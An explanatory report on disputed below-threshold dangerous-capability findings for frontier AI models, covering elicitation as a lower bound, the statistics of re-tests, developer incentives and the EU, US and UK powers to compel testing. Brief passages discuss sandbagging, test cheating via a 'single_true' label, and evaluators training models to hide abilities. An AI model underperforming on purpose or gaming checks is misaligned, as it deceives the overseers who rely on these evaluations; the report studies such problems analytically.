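# Independent Re-Evaluation of AI Models When a Below-Threshold Finding Is Disputed

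## What a below-threshold finding says and how it comes to be disputed

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. They mainly worry about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development. Often a company concludes that a new model is below the level of ability that would require stronger safeguards, and publishes that conclusion, which is called a below-threshold finding. Outsiders sometimes doubt the finding, and one response is a re-evaluation, in which a party other than the one that made the finding examines it afresh. If that party runs the model again, the re-evaluation is a re-test.

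### Evaluations, thresholds and frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in a field where skill could cause harm. Methods differ in cost and strength of evidence, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. Automated question sets are quick but shallow. Red teaming, in which experts try to work through a harmful scenario with the model's help, takes longer and probes deeper. Uplift studies, which compare people with and without access to the model, also take longer and probe deeper.

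CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, considers a skill dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A high score alone doesn't meet that standard. For example, a model might explain uranium enrichment perfectly, but the user would still need centrifuges.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by the developer, at which stronger safeguards or other duties apply. A safety framework is the published policy in which a developer names any such thresholds and commits to a response. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the non-profit evaluator METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish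 one and comply with it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, contains a typical threshold, called CB-2. It covers AI able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose lack is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The policy's footnotes specify that the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and that the user might be a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. The model counts as a substitute if the team could use it to get from design to deployment when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists.

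### From threat to conclusion

Nobody can test that directly, since doing so would mean having a team build the weapon. Instead, the evaluator (whoever tests the model, inside or outside the company) starts from a threat, chooses a safe proxy task that requires some of the same skills, records the model's score, compares it with a cut-off, and draws a conclusion about the threat.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, shows every step for CB-2. One proxy task is an RNA design puzzle. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a number attached, but is not told what the number measures. It must predict the numbers for further sequences and then design new sequences that would score high. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US labor market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic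 treats a mean score above the 75th percentile of these people as notable and uses their best score as a second, higher cut-off. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a million tokens of text. It passed the lower cut-off on both prediction and design, and one attempt beat the best human at prediction. It also passed the cut-off on another automated test, which required predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly.

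Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. It regards passing the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for a model to replace a specialist, so it also used red teaming. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that few people in the world could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The reviewers also said the model rarely produced novel ideas, went along with weak plans until someone challenged it, and made mistakes that only an experienced user would catch. These weaknesses were decisive, though Anthropic acknowledges "some uncertainty" in the judgment.

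A model found to be below a threshold can still cause harm. In June 2026 Anthropic had also placed the preceding model, Mythos 5, below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A developer can reach a below-threshold finding more quickly through a relative assessment, which Frontier Model Forum describes as showing that a new model scores consistently lower than an older one already judged safe. This is cheap, and reasonable for a model well behind the frontier, but any mistake in the older finding carries over to the new one. A bottleneck assessment depends on experts having identified the right obstacle, such as laboratory skill, and on the model failing to remove it. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of the harmful process in a safe version,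 with and without the model. This requires fewer assumptions but much more money and time.

### A claim of absence

Whatever the route, a below-threshold finding is a negative result. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that this evaluator did not get the model to do it with these prompts, these tools and this much computing. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. Because a test score is strictly a lower bound on ability, a below-threshold finding is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it.

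OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows what an evaluator can do when tests no longer support a below-threshold finding. Part of the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that finds unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and builds working exploits for them without human help. On August 7, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had the ability, but it tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. Three and a half weeks and many tests later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. If OpenAI had read its preliminary results as a failure to prove danger, it could have published an incorrect below-threshold finding in August.

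### The 2025 critique of evaluation reports

The best-known general complaint about below-threshold findings is that readers cannot see how the scores lead to the conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found strong model performance alongside reassuring conclusions, with little explanation of how the two fit together.

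OpenAI's report on its o3 model is his first case. The company wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have crossed its High threshold. Of the four biology tests it reported, the model did well on one that OpenAI described as nearly saturated, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. OpenAI did not explain why o3 was still below the threshold. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of weapons development. The published evidence was six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison, so a reader could not tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

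Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 together with the larger Opus 4, which it treated as possibly dangerous, but judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold. It published cut-offs for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests determined the decision. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Stein-Perlman objects that a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

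Stein-Perlman argues that the reports fail to support the findings, without claiming that the findings are false. For example, Meta ran cyber tests with poor elicitation, and other researchers who repeated them raised one set of scores from 5% to 100%. He grants that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, but he faults the reasoning behind that finding. He also calls his elicitation examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic count. When a reader asked what followed from his argument, he answered that he did not know, and that he did not expect test results to change companies' decisions much in practice. Another reader found the argument a bit circular and asked who decides what a good evaluation is.

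Anthropic's 2026 documents partly answer the complaint. The Mythos 5.1 system card gives cut-offs with a rationale for each and identifies the expert judgments on which the conclusion rested. Reporting standards such as STREAM, a checklist for what evaluation reports should contain, encourage similar disclosure. Anthropic has done less to address the other half of the complaint, which is about what result would change its mind. It writes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That is candid, but it leaves outsiders with no agreed number to test against.

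### Which link a dispute attacks

People who reject a below-threshold finding may be rejecting quite different parts of it, and whether a re-test is any use depends on which.

A dispute may be about whether the proxy task measures the right thing. Anthropic has used a test in which the model designs DNA fragments that assemble into a virus but evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that this score tracks what would work in a laboratory, because the grading can reject valid approaches and accept designs that would yield no functioning virus. It intends to retire the test, and running it again would reproduce the fault. A new task sometimes helps. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing, OpenAI worried about contamination (the answers might have been in the training data) and built a replacement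 from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. But no new score can show how closely a task matches the real harm. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing the practical work. A second evaluator who measures protocols more carefully will not persuade someone who thinks they are the wrong thing to measure.

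A re-test is most useful when the dispute is about elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older model. The gap between the two evaluators' scores for that model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, though he allows that there may be a good reason for the difference. A re-test under stated conditions could show whether he is right. If the second evaluator gets the model over the cut-off by fair means, the original finding loses its basis, whereas a second low score only makes the finding somewhat more believable.

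A dispute over scoring may not require running the model again. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts at each task, which raised it to about 0.72. Anyone with the records of the individual attempts can do this recalculation. Which score matters depends on the threat. An attacker who can run a model many times and recognize a good result benefits from the higher one. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries, because it reasoned that a developer or user could probably raise a 10% success rate without much trouble.

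A finding can also be disputed because the cut-off is unclear. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have put it above. In one exercise, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, against 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. If a re-test produced an estimate of 20 days, nobody could say whether the model had crossed the threshold. Better data can help to place a cut-off on a particular test, as the results from the 57 human participants did for the RNA puzzle. But setting the threshold itself means deciding how much risk to accept, and that decision belongs to whoever has the authority to make it.

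The last kind of dispute concerns the version tested. A model changes during training, and evaluators often receive an early copy. METR (2026) published its observations on Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day the model was released, but they dated from September 23 and came from an earlier snapshot. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes in its summary that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot, but two pages later it writes that red teaming drew on an earlier version with its refusals trained away. Anthropic suspects that this version showed the disqualifying weaknesses more strongly than the released model does, but it reports seeing similar weaknesses in the final model and lowers its confidence only modestly. Re-testing the released weights with refusals removed would settle the question for that release.

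### Who raises disputes

Independent researchers and commentators raise many of these disputes, usually with only the published report and ordinary access to the model. They are therefore well placed to challenge the reasoning and the cut-offs, though they can still do some testing. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post reported finding previously unknown software flaws with Claude Sonnet 4, and attributed the companies' weaker results to a lack of skill.

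Outside evaluators such as METR can challenge a developer's score with one of their own. But they need the developer's consent for access and, to some extent, for what they publish. METR worked on Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess their thresholds. Regulators can therefore ask whether a company followed its own procedure without first proving that its model is dangerous. Anthropic itself argues that third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, because actors may differ greatly in their ideas of good risk assessment.

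Governments of countries that build no frontier models have the same stake in whether a below-threshold finding is correct, because pathogens and cyberattacks can cross borders and a mistaken finding exposes their citizens too. But they have no domestic frontier developer to question, and few could run a demanding re-test alone. For them, a dispute is likely to begin with doubts about a report that someone else wrote on a model they can access only as customers.

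## Why a second test often finds more capability

People who ask for a re-test usually expect it to find more capability than the original test did. They have a good argument, which starts from the point that a test score is a lower bound on ability. But a second score can also be higher for reasons unrelated to what the model can do.

### The lower-bound argument

A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only reflect a clumsy prompt or too little time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish a minimum for what a model can do, but never a maximum. In their view, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. More fine-tuning or a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act as an agent) might turn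 a failure into a success. Their example is the repeat of Meta's cyber tests, in which a new scaffold accounted for most of the rise in the score. The scaffold raised it to 71% with a single attempt per task, and allowing several attempts raised it further.

A model sometimes fails a test because it refuses to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63% on a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, well under the 80% cut-off. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and when OpenAI counted every such response as a success, the score rose to 90%. The true score presumably lies between the two, and an evaluator with a version of the model that does not refuse could estimate it more accurately.

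Suppose two evaluators give the same model the same tasks, and one reports 30% and the other 50%. Both scores can be correct, because a model that can reach 50% can also reach 30%. Each is a lower bound on the model's capability, and the higher one is more informative. Averaging them to 40% would be a mistake, because it would count the weaker evaluator's failures against the model.

The second evaluator can also build on the first's work by rerunning the original method unchanged, then trying better prompts, more attempts or new tools, and keeping whichever setup scores highest. Apart from noise, the result can only match or beat the original score. This requires the first team to disclose its method and the second to have access to the model that is at least as good. An outsider limited to the public product, with its refusals and filters, may be unable to reproduce the developer's score.

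OpenAI writes that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities" and that other prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more than its own tests or those of its outside partners did. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) infer that a developer's assessment is inherently incomplete, because a third party with more computing power, a better scaffold or different hunches about the model's strengths can bring out more capability. They therefore want developers to publish their scores as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

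Small weaknesses in a test can compound into a large elicitation gap, the difference between what the test drew out of a model and what better elicitation could draw out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) give the example of a test that falls slightly short in nine respects. If each shortfall preserves 95% of the model's ability, the test shows only 63% of it. At 90% each, it shows 39%. The calculation treats the nine as independent, although in practice a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. They were also studying academic papers, many of which test old models with bare prompts, and a developer's own safety team should do better. Still, they are right that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

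### How much another test adds

A toy calculation illustrates the size of the gain. Suppose the highest score the model could reach on some test is C, and any method an evaluator tries is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and C. A single method then averages C/2. The chance that n independent methods all score below x is (x/C)^n, so the expected best score is nC/(n+1). The best of two methods averages 2C/3, and the best of three averages 3C/4.

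So the second method adds a sixth of the ceiling and the third adds only a twelfth. Real scores are not spread evenly, and evaluators do not pick their methods at random. But for any distribution, each new method adds less on average than the one before, provided that the methods are independent draws from it. If several teams have already made serious attempts to overturn a finding and failed, one more attempt is unlikely to change much.

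Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a battery of tests. They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and use the highest level that any test reveals as their estimate. The detection rate k measures how readily the tests detect ability at a given level. If k is the same all along the scale, the estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the true level. Their formula implies that if another evaluator adds an independent battery with the same detection rate, the combined rate doubles and the shortfall halves.

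Their model also shows the risk of testing too little at the top of the scale. In one scenario, the danger threshold is 5, but the detection rate collapses above 6 because nobody has built tests for more serious dangers. Evaluators whose tests are also fairly weak below 6 have a 40% chance of never detecting that the threshold was crossed, even as models climb to 10. A second battery of the same quality would reduce this to about 16%, but again only if it is independent of the first. Two evaluators who use the same question sets are likely to miss the same things.

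Luck alone can make the second result higher. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, an evaluator who runs it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no success (0.9^10). A second evaluator who then repeats the ten runs with the same setup has a 65% chance of seeing at least one. They may report an ability that the first team missed, even though their elicitation was no better.

Ten failed runs in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a success, and the result applies only to the prompt and scaffold tested. A 1% success rate can still matter, because an attacker who could make 300 attempts and recognize a success would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

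### When a higher score does not mean more ability

Nothing so far implies that the second evaluator is better than the first. Two equally good teams that work independently will each beat the other half the time. In the toy example, each team's score averages C/2, while the better of the two scores averages 2C/3. Second tests will usually score higher only if something favors them, which may be knowledge of the earlier method, more time, newer tools, or how findings come to be disputed.

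Outsiders dispute scores that look too low, rather than a random sample. Suppose that in the toy example they dispute a score only if it falls in the bottom half of the range. The disputed scores average C/4, and an independent team of equal skill will beat them three times out of four. Anyone who looked only at disputed cases would wrongly conclude that second evaluators were more skilled.

Below-threshold findings are also a selected group, because a high score would have led to a different finding. If a model's true ability is exactly at the threshold, random error puts half of its possible scores below it. Those scores fall short by 0.8 standard deviations on average, assuming normally distributed errors. Only they produce a below-threshold finding, so an identical repeat will score 0.8 standard deviations higher on average and will cross the threshold half the time. The effect disappears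 for a model far below the threshold. Publication probably adds further selection, since a re-test that finds a dangerous ability gets more attention than one that confirms the developer's result.

Taking the higher of two scores biases the result upward. If two evaluators' methods are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the higher score will, on average, exceed either method's long-run average by about 0.56 standard deviations. For example, if each evaluator uses a separate set of 100 pass-or-fail tasks and the model succeeds at half of them, one standard deviation is 5 points and the overstatement is nearly 3. That is enough to put a model above a threshold it was already close to.

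Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, study the same bias on public leaderboards, where the top model has the highest of many noisy scores. They estimate that luck inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they attribute 0.9 points of the leaders' 79.2% to luck. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks. The bias is also smaller when evaluators use the same tasks, because an easy set then raises both scores. Many tests for dangerous capabilities have far fewer tasks than SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's tests of Astra include one with 22 hacking challenges and another with 41 software bugs.

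How much noise matters depends on how far the score is from the cut-off. OpenAI tested Astra on predicting how small changes to a human protein, SHP2, affect its function. The ordinary version scored 0.40, and a safeguards-off version, which does not refuse, scored 0.35. Removing refusals should not make a model worse at this task, so the difference is probably noise or a side effect of the extra training. OpenAI reported the higher score. The cut-off was 0.60, so an error of 0.05 either way would not have changed the finding. The same is true of a test on how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, where the two versions scored 0.42 and 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75. A second evaluator would need a much better method, not just a lucky run, to overturn these results.

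Ambitious elicitation makes the selection problem worse. An evaluator who tries fifty prompts and reports the best result is reporting the highest of fifty noisy scores. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, show that a winning prompt's score on the tasks used to choose it can be too optimistic, sometimes by enough to change whether the tuned prompt looks better than the default. They propose freezing a shortlist of setups, choosing among them on one set of fresh tasks, and scoring the choice on another. Without some such separation, a modest improvement after a long search is weak evidence of greater capability.

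This correction applies to average scores, not to a single feat that an evaluator can verify. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and combined them into a working attack, first against a build that lacked some protections and then, after 12 more hours, against the official release. If the danger lies in the model doing something once, one verified success shows that it can, no matter how many prompts OpenAI had tried beforehand.

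The higher of two scores is the better measure of a model's ability only if its successes are genuine. Cheating, leaked answers and bad grading can all push a score above the model's real ability. In a test that asked which of five proteins binds to a target, OpenAI found that some interim versions of its models had worked out from a label in the test software, which included the words "single_true", that there was only one right answer. Riegler and colleagues had one AI model grade 225 attempts to get harmful material out of another, Claude Sonnet 4. The grader counted 40% as successful, but a human who read those responses found nothing in them that would help anyone cause harm. The grader had often given credit for neatly structured refusals.

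A genuine score can also reflect the whole system rather than the model. Riegler and colleagues built a bug-finding system around a very small model, and it found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. When they removed the hand-made parts, such as a library of known exploits, the model alone produced no confirmed crash for any of the nine. They tested only one program and had refined the system against it over five versions, so the exact numbers will not carry over. The result is still a reason to interpret re-tests with care. The nine successes are a lower bound on what the whole system can do, but they are weak evidence of what the model can do unless an attacker could build the other parts too.

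### What developers stand to gain from a low score

A developer has more incentive to get high scores on public benchmarks than on danger tests. High scores in mathematics or programming help sell a model, so the company has good reason to look for the best prompts and tools. A high score on a danger test may oblige it to add safeguards or delay the release. The company can avoid this without falsifying anything by stopping work on improving the test a little early, because a failure that nobody investigates looks the same as a lack of ability.

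Bova and colleagues describe two ways a first test could understate a model's capability. Competition to release first takes time and money away from testing, especially from tests for the most serious dangers, which are the hardest to build. Motivated reasoning may also lead staff to dismiss early warnings as false alarms and spend the time left before a deadline justifying the dismissal, perhaps even by adding new tests. Both mechanisms are plausible, but Bova and colleagues present them as barriers to good testing and do not measure how often they occur.

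Companies do not always want low scores. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, accuses AI companies of using "somewhat scary capability results to their own advantage". A model that comes close to a danger threshold sounds impressive without triggering the consequences of crossing it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes the "on the cusp" wording about o3, which would fit this pattern, though nothing shows that OpenAI chose it for that reason. With Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes and placed the model in its highest category for cyber risk, which a company determined to get low scores would not have done.

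Second evaluators have incentives too. A startling result brings them attention, but those who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to embarrass it. Incentives therefore justify asking how hard the first team tried, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much it missed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the broader point that gaps in an evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists.

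### Whose efforts the test has to match

A below-threshold finding needs an upper bound on what the model can do, but test scores alone give only lower bounds. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains how an evaluator can try to get from a lower bound to an upper one. The evaluator decides whom or what they are worried about, rather than asking what the model could do in anyone's hands. They then measure what a stand-in at least as dangerous achieves. How good the stand-in has to be depends on whether the threat is a person who misuses the model or the model itself.

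For misuse, Redwood Research describes human-bounding elicitation, which sets an upper bound on what a hostile person could get out of the model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold for it. The evaluators have to be more capable than the attackers they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model and are each likely to be more skilled. If this team cannot get dangerous help from the model, lone terrorists probably cannot either, even if a better team could.

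Barnett and Thiergart agree that this can work in principle. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safeguards and the ability to fine-tune it. But these advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators can match a state, which has large resources and keeps its abilities secret. Writing in 2024, they thought that evaluations fell well short of the standard even for misuse, and were extremely likely to overlook important threats or elicit too little of a model's capability.

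Attackers also get better over time, because they can read published research on prompting and scaffolds. No red team can anticipate everything the research community will invent in the following years. Redwood Research therefore suggests judging a model under present conditions and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. This is enough as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer can still respond. If a re-test a year later finds more capability, the original finding may have been correct when the developer made it, but it no longer holds.

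The other purpose is what Redwood Research calls generalization-bounding elicitation. It sets an upper bound on what the model might do by its own choice if real use triggers dangerous behavior that the test did not. Here, evaluators have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the model itself could use them, so being more skilled than a terrorist is not enough.

An evaluator might prompt a version of the model without safeguards to do its best, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. Either method can underestimate the model's capability even if the model is not deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). A model trained to copy human demonstrations may do worse than it would with its own strategies, which can differ from people's. On RE-Bench's AI research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training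 by trial and error can avoid this problem, but there may be too many possible strategies to search. If people can neither demonstrate the best strategy nor recognize it, they cannot reward the model for using it.

Barnett and Thiergart believe that no amount of extra testing of this kind can establish an upper bound on the capabilities of a model that acts on its own. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation a "messy empirical question" and suggests testing the elicitation itself, by training a model to hide an ability that the evaluators know it has and checking whether their methods recover it. The disagreement is largely about how far such evidence applies to abilities that nobody has seen. Redwood Research concedes that this check covers only abilities that someone has already observed, and that it becomes less certain as models become more capable. A developer could also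 leave a safety margin between the measured score and the cut-off.

A higher score can therefore have different consequences for different thresholds. Suppose a second team raises a score after six months of work with resources that only a state could afford. That result undermines a below-threshold finding about state attackers, but it barely affects one about amateurs unless the team's methods become cheap or public. If the threshold is about a model acting on its own, the high cost of the team's work is not reassuring, because the model might be able to use the ability without the team's help.

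## Who can require a re-test and who can carry it out

No evaluator can re-test a closed model without access from its developer. Of the EU, the US federal government and the UK, only the EU has explicitly empowered a public body to test a general-purpose model over the developer's objection. American and British government testers need the developer's cooperation, which the developer can refuse, at least on paper.

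### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, several powers that build on one another. The process can begin under Article 90, which allows a panel of independent scientists to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must state the facts and its reasons, but it need not prove that the model has a dangerous ability. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance with the Act. In a dispute over scoring, for example, it could ask for the records of individual attempts.

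*Article 92*, in the European Commission's official text, gives the AI Office the power to re-test models. After consulting a board of representatives from the member states, the Office can evaluate a model if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the panel, though it does not have to wait for one. These powers could help critics who think a developer's scores do not support its conclusion, because the Office has grounds to test the model if the developer's internal documents do not explain the reasoning either.

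Independent researchers and foreign governments have no right to start an evaluation, though they can send evidence to the panel or the AI Office. A company that builds products on another firm's model can file a formal complaint that the developer has infringed the Act. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them.

The developer cannot lawfully refuse an evaluation. The AI Office may first talk with the developer about the company's internal tests and safeguards, but a formal request for access comes with a deadline and a warning of fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, and make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see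 which tests the evaluators run.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 93, the AI Office may hold another dialogue first, and if the developer offers safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A developer could therefore accept stronger safeguards without conceding that its below-threshold finding was wrong. In an emergency, the Commission can act sooner and keep a model off the market. This requires at least a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, so a suspicion that the model is more capable than reported would not be enough by itself.

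This process may be too slow for a disputed release. For example, the Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a newer model could easily replace the disputed one before the evaluation ends. The Act also covers only models that a company places on the EU market, so it probably does not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched only for US organizations. Article 92 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has used it, or the related powers, to examine a disputed finding.

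Developers can also sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that helps them show compliance with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. The first exemption could cover the cases that most need outside evaluation, because a developer could skip it after wrongly concluding that its new model is no more dangerous than the last. Signatories also choose their own evaluators, and a critic cannot use the Code to demand a second evaluation.

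### The United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for developers to share new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The process was to be voluntary, and according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the order ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. A planned release starts the review, so nobody has to dispute a finding or present evidence. The government's test can still serve as a re-test if the developer has already reached its own conclusion.

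Outsiders cannot tell which tests the government runs or what result would worry it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would show the framework only to selected companies that might take part. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) notes that the review also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download.

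It is hard to say whether a developer can really refuse a voluntary test. Quartz (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Yet in June the government had sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led the company to withdraw its most advanced models. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI limited the model to government-vetted partners. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline.

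The federal testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of several from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the audits are annual, a critic who doubts a finding may have to wait for the next one. An audit also does not necessarily include a re-test, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety framework without running the model.

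### The United Kingdom and the White House request

The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in 2023. AISI tests leading models before release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and that only legislation could change this. AISI can request a model on any evidence, and the developer can refuse without giving a reason.

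In September 2026 this arrangement broke down. On September 9, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had for the first time missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

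A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That concern is plausible for a model that can find unknown software flaws. The official also said that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). That is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access to Anthropic's models, unless US agencies had finished their own reviews in time on those occasions.

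On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was longer, because AISI already lacked access to the model by September 9. If the institute had doubted Anthropic's below-threshold finding for Mythos 5.1 that month, it could not have used early access to check it. The reversal allowed developers to share their models but did not require them to.

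### States without a frontier developer

A state that has no frontier developer can still test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It can download a model, run it on its own computers, train it to stop refusing requests, and publish the results. The developer cannot cut off the state's access or edit its report.

Such tests also provide some information about closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. So a state that tests the best open models learns roughly what closed models could do about half a year ago, at least in cybersecurity.

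Testing open models is useful for national defense, because attackers can download the same models. It rarely settles a dispute about a newer closed model, since a weaker model's failure is no evidence that a stronger one would fail too. But if an open model that is clearly weaker overall scores above the threshold on a dangerous task, a developer will struggle to argue that its own model's low score on that task shows the most the model can do.

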